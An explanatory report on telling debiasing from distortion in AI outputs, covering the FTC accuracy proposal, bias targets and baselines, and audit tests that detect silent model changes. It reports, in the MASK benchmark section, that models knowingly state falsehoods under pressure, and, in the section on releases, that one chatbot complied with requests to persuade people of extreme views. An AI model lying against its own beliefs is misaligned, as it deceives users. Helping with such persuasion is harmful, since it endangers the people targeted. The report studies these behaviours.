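# Telling debiasing from distortion in AI model outputs

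## What does it mean to correct or to distort a model's outputs?

Debiasing is any deliberate change to a model or its surroundings that aims to reduce bias in the model's outputs, whether or not it succeeds. A company might rebalance the text a chatbot learns from, retrain the chatbot to stop assuming that nurses are women, or raise the scores a lending model gives to one group of applicants. These changes all alter the outputs, but they don't necessarily make them more accurate. People often disagree about whether a particular change does, because "accurate" can mean agreement with several different things.

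In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The statement would treat it as deceptive to consumers to steer a model away from accurate outputs without disclosing this. Critics replied that reducing bias often raises accuracy, because bias is "itself a source of inaccurate AI outputs" (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026).

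### Where a developer can change the outputs

A language model is the program behind a chatbot. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as a probability distribution whose purpose is to approximate the distribution of texts in a language; the closer the approximation, the better the model. In practice the model works on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the steps:

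P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Run the same opening many times and the probabilities turn into frequencies. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "The woman works as a" 7,000 times and counted the jobs that came back. Waitress made up 14% of them and nurse 11%.

Those probabilities come from a first round of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that the model picks up grammar and facts along with whatever biases the text contains. This training does not check whether sentences are true. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet follow instructions.

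Developers can first change a model's outputs when they choose its training text. If the text nearly always pairs "engineer" with "he", they can remove some of it, add other text, or swap the pronouns.

Post-training comes next and covers all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It includes learning from human ratings and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or ratings. At this stage, a developer can aim for a particular number. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, fine-tuned models so that the balance of male and female words attached to each job moved towards a split they had chosen in advance.

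A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and add instructions before the user's input. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), commenting on the FTC proposal in 2026, cites OpenAI's "Model Spec", a published document of directions for ChatGPT. Its directions include answering factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and not responding with erotica or gore. Both change outputs, but only the first concerns accuracy.

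Sampling settings can turn a slight skew in a model's probabilities into a total one in its outputs, without any retraining. The best known setting is temperature, a number T that reshapes the probabilities before the software picks a token. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. At a temperature of 1, the software writes "she" 40% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is about 31%, and it approaches zero as the temperature does. A related setting, top-k, discards everything except the k most probable tokens. Kirk and colleagues kept both settings at their defaults because they wanted to see what a non-expert would get from the unadjusted model.

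The output filter comes last. It is a rule or second model that blocks, replaces or rewrites an answer the main model has already produced. It changes what the user sees without changing the main model's probabilities.

Some models produce predictions instead of text. A predictive model takes facts about a person and returns the probability of an outcome, such as an applicant repaying a loan or a defendant failing to appear in court. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) uses lending and pretrial release as its running examples. A developer can change such a model by altering its data, retraining it, or adjusting its scores afterwards, and the same dispute follows over whether the change corrects or distorts the outputs. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn recommendation algorithm that promoted men over women because men hunted for jobs more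 aggressively, not because of their qualifications. The algorithm may have been quite good at predicting who would apply, but it was a poor guide to who could do the job.

### Four frequencies that people confuse

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a thousand short stories about a carpenter and counts how many of the carpenters are women. That share is the output frequency. It can be compared with three others: the training frequency, which is the share of women among carpenters in the text the model learned from; the world frequency, which is the share of women among working carpenters; and the desired frequency, which is the share someone thinks the stories should have. Any two of these can differ, and people who argue about bias are often comparing different pairs.

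Text does not represent the world evenly. Authors, for example, are far more common in Wikipedia than in labour surveys. Writers also choose which details to mention. People call a blue banana blue but rarely call a yellow one yellow, so a count of colour words near "banana" would mislead anyone who had never seen the fruit. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, tested whether writers likewise mention a worker's gender more when it is unusual for the job, as in "female carpenter". They searched about 119 billion words of Reddit and 3 billion words of Wikipedia for such phrases and compared the counts with US labour statistics.

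The banana theory fit the data poorly. If it were right, writers would mention gender more often for jobs with more lopsided gender ratios, but the correlation was weak on Reddit (0.13) and slightly negative on Wikipedia (−0.12). The share of women in a job was a better predictor on Reddit, with a correlation of 0.49. Writers attached both "male" and "female" more often to jobs that women dominate. The study counted only adjectives attached to job titles, not pronouns or names. Still, the result is a warning against relying on a simple rule, even a plausible one, to infer facts about the world from text.

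Text also reflects people's beliefs. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) compared models' choices with people's ratings of how male or female a job seems and with the labour statistics. The researchers expected the models to follow the beliefs more closely where the two differed.

The output frequency can differ from the training frequency because of the interventions described above and, less obviously, because of how the question is asked. Suppose one candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election. A good assistant asked who will win may name that candidate nearly every time, because that is the best single answer. The output frequency is then close to 100%, even though the assistant has made no mistake. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the general point that a question to an instructed model yields a distribution over preferred responses, which is generally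 not the distribution of events. An auditor who compares the frequency of answers with the frequency of real events could therefore report a bias that is only an effect of how the auditor asked the question.

Researchers can compare a model's outputs directly with the world where good statistics exist. After rescaling GPT-2's outputs to match the make-up of the workforce, Kirk and colleagues found that its shares of women were close to the US figures for most jobs. In jobs where women hold less than a quarter of posts, GPT-2's share was too high by 8.7 percentage points on average, and in jobs where they hold more than three quarters, it was too low by 6.5 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as GPT-2 *correcting* for society's skew, but a labour statistician would call the same gap an error.

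### No correction without a target

People can reasonably describe the same change as a correction or a distortion if they judge it by different standards. This report calls such a standard a target, meaning the facts, frequencies or stated norm that the outputs are supposed to match. A correction is a change that brings outputs closer to a named target, and a distortion is one that moves them further away. Neither definition depends on the developer's motives, so a politically motivated change can be a correction and a well-meant one can be a distortion.

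Without a target the two words have no content, and the arithmetic shows why. Shrestha and Srinivasan define bias as deviation from a desired distribution, and they try two: an even split between men and women in every job, and the split in the US labour statistics. For each job they compute

D = ½ Σ t(g) ln( t(g) / p(g) )

where the sum runs over the two genders g, t is the target share and p is the model's share. The score is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero when the two agree.

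Dental assistants in the United States are 8% men and 92% women. Suppose a model splits them evenly. Its score is 0 against an even target and 0.21 against the labour statistics. If a developer fine-tunes the model until its split is 30% men and 70% women, the score rises to 0.04 against the even target and falls to 0.07 against the labour statistics. The same edit is a distortion if the target is an even split and a correction if the target is the labour statistics.

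Shrestha and Srinivasan tested chat models from the Llama and Qwen families and found no bias relative to an even split, but notable bias relative to labour statistics. The same models can therefore be correctly described as biased or unbiased, depending on the target.

The view that facts are the only proper target, and that everything else is politics, is right for a question such as the capital of Australia, where nobody needs to name a target. It has some merit for frequencies too. Shrestha and Srinivasan point to health chatbots, where the risk of a disease really varies with age and sex, so an even split would mislead patients. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* likewise warns that "sanitized" outputs may misstate what is statistically true.

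Matching a model's outputs to "the facts" often requires first choosing a country and a year. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) compares models with official figures from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, and a model can hardly match all four at once. Other requests have no fact to match. If a person asks for one bedtime story about a carpenter, neither a woman nor a man in the leading role would be false.

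*The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's job recommendations often followed the real gender balance of occupations, while its salary estimates for men and women were almost equal and so understated the real pay gap. Whether those estimates are a distortion depends on what the user wants to know. They are wrong as an account of what women in a trade currently earn, but they may be what a user needs when deciding what salary to ask for. Because the same chatbot often matched real conditions on jobs but not on pay, a single verdict on the whole model would not mean much.

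Some definitions of bias leave the choice of reference open without making this explicit. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) defines bias as systematic deviation from a reference distribution of "intended, justified, or normatively fair responses", which are three targets that can conflict.

Mitchell and colleagues more usefully divide bias into statistical and societal. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, caused by unrepresentative samples or faulty measurement. Societal bias is in the world itself, so accurate data can still record arrangements that people have good reason to object to. An edit that removes statistical bias is meant to match the world frequency, while an edit against societal bias is meant to match a desired frequency, which may differ from the world frequency.

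### An example: who will pass the course?

In an invented example, a college uses a model to predict which students will pass a course. The students fall into two groups, A and B, and for simplicity the model gives every student in a group the same chance of passing. The college's records show that 50% of group A and 30% of group B pass. The model predicts 50% for A, which matches the records, but 20% for B. Two engineers each propose an edit.

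| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who pass, according to the records | 50% | 30% |
| Model's prediction before any edit | 50% | 20% |
| Prediction after the first edit | 50% | 30% |
| Prediction after the second edit | 50% | 50% |

Both engineers can honestly call their work debiasing, because both edits raise the figure for B and narrow the gap between the groups. A person who knew only the direction of the change could not tell which edit is a correction.

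The college's registrar, who takes the recorded pass rates as the target, will choose the first edit. A dean can accept those records and still choose the second, believing that the college should expect the same of both groups, perhaps because group B came from worse schools and had less help. A third person might think the records are wrong because examiners marked group B too harshly, and would want to know the pass rate under fair marking before choosing either edit.

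One response to this argument is to separate the prediction from the decision the college makes with it. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues that a model making predictions about jobseekers should describe the world accurately, including its objectionable inequalities, so that a "(hopefully) benevolent" decision-maker can design a rule that compensates for them. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) similarly locates unfairness in the decision rather than the estimate. The course example partly supports this view. If the college gives free tutoring to students with a low predicted chance of passing, the second edit takes tutoring away from group B. If the college turns such students away, the same edit lets them in. The edit is equally far from the recorded pass rates in both cases, but whom it helps depends on the college's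 rule.

That argument depends heavily on the word "hopefully", though. It holds only if a decision-maker sees the accurate figure, cares about the inequality behind it and has the power to act. With a chatbot there is often no such person. The answer goes straight to the user and nobody can apply a fairer rule afterwards, so whoever sets the target for the outputs also makes the decision.

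## Is there an unaltered output to compare with?

Whether a change corrects or distorts a model's outputs depends on what the outputs were before it. The college example had an obvious baseline, since the model predicted 20% for group B until an engineer edited it. Commercial chatbots rarely have one. Their developers make choices at every stage and seldom release intermediate versions, so people who complain that a company has altered a model's outputs often don't say what the unaltered outputs would be.

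"Unaltered output" could mean several things. It could be the output of another version of the system that someone could, at least in principle, run and query: the base model, the previous release, the same model without one step of fine-tuning, or the same model without its output filter or instructions. It could also be a standard to compare the outputs with: the frequencies in the training text, users' expectations, or whatever the model internally represents as true.

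### The base model

The base model is the usual first choice, because it is what exists before a company trains the model to behave like an assistant (post-training). Comparing it with the finished model can show whether a leaning came from post-training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the political leanings of Olmo 3, an openly published model, at several stages of its training by asking it to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting-advice applications. The finished versions favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and opposed tighter limits on migration. The base model leaned in the same directions, though less firmly, so post-training alone does not explain this model's leanings.

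It is harder to say why the base model's leaning was weaker. Post-training may have strengthened an existing tendency. But Ceron and colleagues also note that base models give weak signals because they can't follow instructions, and they found no significant stance in the Olmo base model on two of the eight policy issues. They put each statement to the models in 72 versions and sampled each version 30 times, for 2,160 answers per statement. That averages out accidents of wording, but the base model is still continuing text rather than answering questions.

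Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the pitfalls of evaluating base models, explain that training rewards a base model for plausible continuations, and that even excellent textbooks include wrong answers in order to explain the mistakes. Given a multiple-choice question, a base model may therefore continue with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong, which is a good continuation by the standard of its training. Chan and colleagues compare scoring base models on correctness to testing a system trained to classify tumours on how well it guesses the patient's sex. An auditor can still count how many of a base model's continuations are true, but that count isn't evidence of what the same model would have answered if it had been trained to answer.

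The wording of the prompt can also decide the result. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on an online forum, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models 90%, so some refusing begins before post-training. In a comment under the post, its author adds that an older base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests when the template only marked who was speaking, but all of them, though often clumsily, when a short preface described a "helpful, detailed, and polite" assistant. An auditor who compared Pythia 12B with an assistant that refused 90% could therefore report that post-training had multiplied refusals or slightly reduced them, depending on the prompt.

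Temperature causes a similar problem. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a base model continues a sentence about an engineer with "she" 45% of the time and the post-trained version does so 55% of the time, a change of 10 percentage points. At 0.5 the change is about 20 points, and near zero it is almost 100, because each model then nearly always produces its more likely word.

Recent base models are also less raw than they sound, because many developers now add a stage called mid-training between the first bulk training and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and that the data often include text formatted as instructions. In *Olmo 3* (2025), this stage covers 100 billion tokens. About 5% of them come from Flan, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, and another 1.1% come from a set of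 instructions and answers made for fine-tuning. The mix also includes step-by-step reasoning generated by other companies' models, including Google's Gemini. The developers still call the result Olmo 3 Base. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) puts mid-training for leading coding models at hundreds of billions of tokens, much of it meant to prepare the model for work as a software agent.

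A developer can intervene even in the first round of training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) took web texts that a classifier had scored as significantly harmful and turned them into dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses and explains why. A base model trained on these dialogues already contains a safety intervention. Other developers may get something similar by accident, since the web now holds a lot of text written by chatbots. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that nobody can rule this out for base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" example. But the assistants that people now argue about were not built from davinci-002, so it is of little use for auditing them.

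### Earlier releases and models with one part removed

The previous release is an appealing comparison because people were using it and notice what has changed since. The research group FAR.AI has compared releases this way, testing whether leading chatbots will try to persuade people of extreme views. In August 2025, even the most cautious model it tested tried to do so on plainly harmful topics in about a quarter of cases. In the follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried on such topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all persuasion requests, including some about mass murder.

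This kind of comparison shows which way each product moved but not why, because a new release may combine new training text, new post-training and new instructions. The older version isn't neutral either. If a company distorted last year's model and repaired it this year, comparing the two would make the repair look like a distortion.

Leaving out a single fine-tuning step isolates that step's effect. The developer can test a copy saved just before the step, or train the model again without it. If more training followed the step, the two methods can give different results, because retraining applies the later steps to a different model. Both methods require access that outsiders rarely have. The resulting baseline may also be biased by the training that remains.

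Removing the output filter or the instructions is much easier because it requires no retraining. Comparing the answers with and without these outer layers shows exactly what the layers do, but not what earlier stages did. If fine-tuning has taught a model to avoid a subject, the model will still avoid it with the filter off.

### Training text and users' expectations

The frequencies in a model's training text are an imperfect standard because they partly reflect who publishes the most. The first round of training does aim to match them, so if a model's outputs depart from them, either something has intervened or the model has learned badly. But the text itself can be skewed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million articles from state-controlled media, found that such media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies,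 a Washington think tank, centered its comment to the FTC, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), on this problem. It argues that foreign governments shape the material AI systems learn from, and that the FTC's proposal overlooks this by concentrating on what AI companies do. If that is right, a model's outputs can match its training text and still be distorted before its developer has altered anything.

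The developers of the multilingual model TildeOpen filtered their Russian-language training text for this reason. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a network of websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to reach human readers, and adds that Russia suppresses content that contradicts the official account. The filter made the training text less representative of the web but, if the developers judged the propaganda correctly, closer to the facts. Leaving the text unfiltered would also have been a choice, and arguably a worse one.

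The FTC prefers users' expectations as the standard. In its announcement, it refers to "reasonable consumer expectations for objectivity and accuracy". Unlike the other standards, this one captures what people rely on when they act on an answer. But expectations vary. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique of the proposal, replies that consumers may just as well expect safety, warnings about possible errors, and a system that works as well for them as for other people. Sayyed (2026), in *Sayyed Comments FTC AI Policy Statement*, objects that where a promise is only implied, the FTC needs evidence of what consumers understood. Even good evidence of expectations would supply only a target for the outputs, and wouldn't show what they were before a change.

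### The argument that no natural state exists

Some critics of the FTC conclude that the search for an unaltered output is misguided. ZwillGen argues that no AI system exists before engineering decisions and that it is design choices "all the way down". A model that has only learned to predict text has no special tendency towards truth. If a chatbot is factually reliable, its developers made it so through fine-tuning, instructions and other controls. On this view, it makes little sense to accuse them of suppressing accuracy that was there from the start.

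In a joint comment, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) reach the same conclusion. They argue that a base model is unsuitable for many useful tasks, so a developer has to post-train it, which means choosing which answers to prefer. No stage of the process is purely factual. They add that "accuracy", in the strictest technical sense, means how well a language model matches the text it learned from. By that definition, training a model to stop repeating a popular myth would make it less accurate, because the myth is common in the text.

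For this technical point the groups rely on *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, by Philip Resnik of the University of Maryland. Resnik considers three statements about nurses in the United States today: they work in healthcare, they tend to wear blue on the job, and they would probably wear a dress to a formal event. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means. The second happens to be true, and no one minds if a person or a program uses it. The third is also statistically true, but it would be wrong to meet two well-dressed strangers at a party and assume that the woman is the nurse. Resnik argues that training on word prediction gives a model no basis for telling these statements apart, because it encounters all three as patterns in text. The base model therefore contains no separate set of facts that a developer could recover by removing the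 prejudice.

Post-training doesn't supply such a layer either. The people who rate a model's answers follow a developer's instructions and bring their own views, so learning from their ratings replaces the biases of a huge number of writers with those of a much smaller group. Resnik concedes that the paper doesn't prove that models fail to encode the missing distinctions. The argument also assumes a general-purpose model trained on a vast, unsystematic sample of text, and it might not apply to a model trained on carefully selected material.

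These arguments succeed against the idea of a privileged original. The base model exists, but coming first doesn't make it neutral or truthful. A law or policy requiring developers to return to the model's natural outputs would refer to something that doesn't exist.

Even without a natural state to compare with, people can still say what a change to a model did. Maps have no natural state either, since every map-maker decides what to leave out, but anyone can compare two editions to see which roads have moved, and a surveyor can check which edition places them correctly. ZwillGen itself accepts that people can assess a model against chosen standards, and the three groups accept that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate. Those two points are enough to compare two versions of a model on a stated set of factual questions.

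Developers even build such a comparison into training. Resnik points out that when a model learns from human ratings, its trainers don't optimise for the ratings alone, because the model could then drift into gibberish that happens to score well. They also penalise distance from the model they started with. In the usual form, training maximises

average rating − β × D(new model ‖ starting model)

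where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between the two models' output probabilities, and β sets how heavily distance counts. The starting model in this formula needn't be true or natural. It only has to be specified.

### Comparing two specified versions

The same idea gives a workable definition of an intervention's effect: the difference between the outputs with the intervention and the outputs without it, with everything else fixed. For a question x and a possible answer y,

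effect = P₁(y | x) − P₀(y | x)

where P₁ is the probability of that answer from the system with the intervention and P₀ the probability without it. This is a counterfactual definition, because P₀ describes what the system would have produced had the developer not intervened. "Everything else" includes the wording of the question, the temperature, the instructions and any documents the system looks up.

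To test an instruction or a filter, a developer can run the system with and without it. The comparison takes more care when the intervention is training. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), researchers trained a base model, Qwen3-14B, on equal parts synthetic documents about animal welfare and ordinary text. They needed a control without those documents, but simply leaving them out would have meant less training overall, which might itself have changed the outputs. So they doubled the educational web pages in the control's training data to match the totals, and gave both models the same instruction training with the same random seed. They note that the extra pages may have made the control more capable than the base model alone would have been. An auditor therefore has to say whether "without the intervention" means with nothing in its place or with something neutral in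 its place.

Giving both versions the same later training also partly solves the problem with base models. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports that measurements taken directly on base models did not reliably predict performance after post-training, so the researchers gave every candidate identical fine-tuning and compared the results. An auditor with enough access could likewise compare two assistants that differ only in the disputed step, instead of asking a base model questions it can't follow.

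The definition has a weakness when two interventions have the same effect. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot to add a risk warning to investment advice and also instructs it to do so. The figures in this invented example are the share of answers that carry the warning.

| | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| With the fine-tuning | 99% | 97% |
| Without the fine-tuning | 96% | 5% |

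Removing the instruction alone changes the share by 2 points, and removing the fine-tuning alone changes it by 3. Removing both changes it by 94 points. A company that removed only the instruction could accurately report a small change, but a regulator would learn very little from that result. To fix this, the company can name the version that lacks both and compare with that as well.

### Altered does not mean less accurate

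Comparing two versions of a model's outputs shows whether they changed. Showing that they became less accurate also requires a target, such as the correct answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions before and after an update, and 200 of the answers change. If 100 go from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. If all 200 go from wrong to right, accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, and if all 200 go from right to wrong, it falls by 20. In general, when a fraction d of the answers change, accuracy can rise or fall by at most d. A small d therefore limits how much accuracy could have fallen on those questions, but even a large d doesn't show whether it fell.

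For some questions, an auditor can show that a model's answer changed but not that it became less accurate. ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT's third choice was Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford. If an update made ChatGPT replace Einstein with Ford, an auditor could establish the change by asking often enough, but no one could show that it had made the answer less accurate.

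### Honesty and accuracy

The remaining candidate baseline is what the model internally represents as true. It appeals to people who suspect a company of making a model say things it "knows" to be false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test for this with more than 1,500 examples, each about a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They first put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, for instance by asking it to draft a misleading press statement, and record its statement. Then they ask about the same claim neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no claim. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

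In this scheme, a model is honest when its statements match its beliefs, and accurate when its beliefs match the facts. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The larger models were more accurate but contradicted themselves more readily under pressure. Adding a line that asked for honest and truthful answers improved honesty by 12.2% in one small Llama 2 model and by 8.8% in a larger one, without changing the models' training or what they had learned from it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) later used the same benchmark to test a different intervention, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs.

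Neither score measures whether the sentence a user reads is true, and greater honesty doesn't guarantee that it is. Suppose a model always answers yes or no. Its beliefs are right on 80% of questions, and it contradicts them 30% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Its answers are then true 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 from stating true beliefs, plus 0.3 × 0.2 from contradicting false ones). If a developer cuts the contradictions to 10%, that rises to 74%. But on a subject where the training text repeats a myth, the model's beliefs might be right only 40% of the time. There, the same edit makes the model more honest but lowers the share of true answers from 46% to 42%.

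A further difficulty with using beliefs as a baseline is that they are inferred from outputs. Ren and colleagues infer them from a model's answers to neutral questions, not from its internals, and post-training can change those answers like any others. The method can catch an instruction that makes a model say one thing to customers and another when asked plainly. But if a developer trained a model on a false claim so thoroughly that it gave the same false answer everywhere, the method would count that model as honest.

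## Can an outsider detect that a model's outputs have changed?

A model's developer can run it with and without an intervention and compare the results. An outsider usually has access only to the version the company is currently serving, and the model's name may not identify that version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces what the Chinese company DeepSeek offered to software developers under the name "deepseek-chat". The name stayed the same for 19 months while the company replaced the model behind it through ten documented releases.

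An outsider can still send the same prompts in March and again in June, or compare a company's service with an independent copy of the model. A single different answer doesn't show that the model has changed, because chatbots vary their answers to the same prompt. The auditor needs many answers from each version to test whether both sets came from the same distribution, which statisticians call a two-sample problem. The auditor assumes that they did, calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and flags a change if this would happen rarely. A good test rarely flags an unchanged model (a low false-alarm rate) and usually catches a real change (high power).

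### Model Equality Testing, step by step

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test to check companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes Llama's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so the researchers could run the original themselves as the baseline.

They took 25 short passages at random from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. They collected 250 continuations from each version, an average of ten per passage. To compare two continuations of the same passage, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. If each word is one token, "the bank was founded in 1972" and "the bank was opened in 1972" match in five positions out of six. The measure is crude because one extra word near the start can eliminate nearly all the matches. With small samples, though, it outperformed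 the four alternatives they tried.

They then combined these counts into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the distance is close to zero. Suppose old answers match each other in 12 positions on average, new answers match each other in 14, and old answers match new ones in 11. The distance is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4.

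Whether a distance of 4 is large depends on how much the distance varies by chance. To measure that variation, the researchers drew both samples from the original model, computed the distance, and repeated this 1,000 times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of those distances exceed. An auditor who can't draw that many answers can instead use a permutation test, which pools the two samples, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the distance.

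Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered themselves. They had quantised some, storing the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarked others, adding a hidden statistical signature to the text. The median power was 77.4%. They also fine-tuned a model on computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia passages. After one pass through the code, the test detected the change more than half the time. This is encouraging for auditors, who may not know which subject a developer has been training a model on.

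In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) run by nine companies, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and on the Wikipedia task the outputs of its version of a small Llama model were about as far from the original's as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were.

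### Newer tests

An honest company can fail a test like this. Companies choose their own temperature, software and default instructions, often without documenting them, and each choice shifts the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, warn that differences in software alone can produce false results. They also found that a dishonest company could escape detection by substituting a quantised model for only some requests. When a fifth of the answers came from the substitute, Model Equality Testing flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an unchanged model.

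In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies address both problems. They score each answer by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it, which requires that model's weights. They then find the temperature that best fits the whole batch, to allow for the company's general settings, and count the answers that are still extremely surprising. Across 26 endpoints that they judged honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 test settings, 200 requests costing under $0.16 gave them at least a 69% chance of catching a company that substituted 10% of its answers. When they set Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same honest variation, it had no power. Neither did a test that *DiFR* (2025) describes, in which the auditor ranks one answer from the company against about 100 from a local copy of the model.

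That tolerance suits a customer checking whether the right model is answering, but it is less suitable for a bias audit, because a developer can steer answers through the default instructions that the method treats as legitimate variation.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask models for random digits and strings. Each model's answers deviate from randomness in a distinctive way, so they work as a fingerprint. When a sufficiently distinct substitute model supplied 30% of the answers, the researchers detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. If they already had the substitute's fingerprint, they could also estimate its share to within four percentage points. But when they compared companies offering the same model, they flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in quantisation and software. An alarm is therefore weak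 evidence that anyone has steered the answers.

Some companies also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain far more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and average the logarithms of these probabilities. They then use a permutation test to compare the averages from two dates. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its AUC, the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, was 0.915, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing (0.5 is chance). A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 instead of $146.

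Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints. When they asked several companies about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. The researchers couldn't determine what had changed themselves, because their method doesn't distinguish a retrained model from new hardware. The method also works only on endpoints that return probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter did.

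A method that needs only the answers comes close to this sensitivity. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable. At a temperature of zero, the software normally picks the same token every time, but when two are tied its choice varies between them. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and then one token disappears from the answers. Three draws from an even tie will all match a quarter of the time, so the researchers use five prompts rather than one. They reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best answers-only method. In 23 days they found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different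 model.

All such tests assume that a company gives auditors the same answers it gives customers, but the company could try to recognise the test prompts and answer them differently.

### How many answers does an auditor need?

A regulator will often want to know about one kind of answer. Suppose a chatbot used to mention nuclear power in 21% of its answers about clean energy, and an auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 30%. With n answers from each version, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

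√((0.21 × 0.79 + 0.30 × 0.70) / n) = √(0.3759 / n)

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the conventional rule that the smallest reliably detectable change is 2.8 standard errors. That figure is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives 80% power. The rise is 0.09, so the auditor needs

n = 2.8² × 0.3759 / 0.09² ≈ 364

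answers from each version. Detecting a rise half as large, to 25.5%, would take about 1,380.

An auditor who collected only 100 answers from each version would miss the rise to 30% more than two-thirds of the time. A report of "no significant change" from such a small sample would therefore be almost no evidence that the model is unchanged. When a test finds no change, Kaplan states how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan also checks the method by sampling the same model twice. In one set of 40 such comparisons, the method reported a difference in two, which is the 5% expected by chance.

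The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and represent the topic. If all 364 answers are to the same question, they can show a change on that question but not on clean energy in general. Six rewordings of a question are not six independent questions, so Kaplan treats all rewordings of a question as one unit.

### Checking hundreds of topics

Auditors rarely know in advance which topic to check. If an auditor tests 300 topics, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 15 will appear to have shifted even if nothing has changed. A critic who published only those 15 would have a persuasive but meaningless list.

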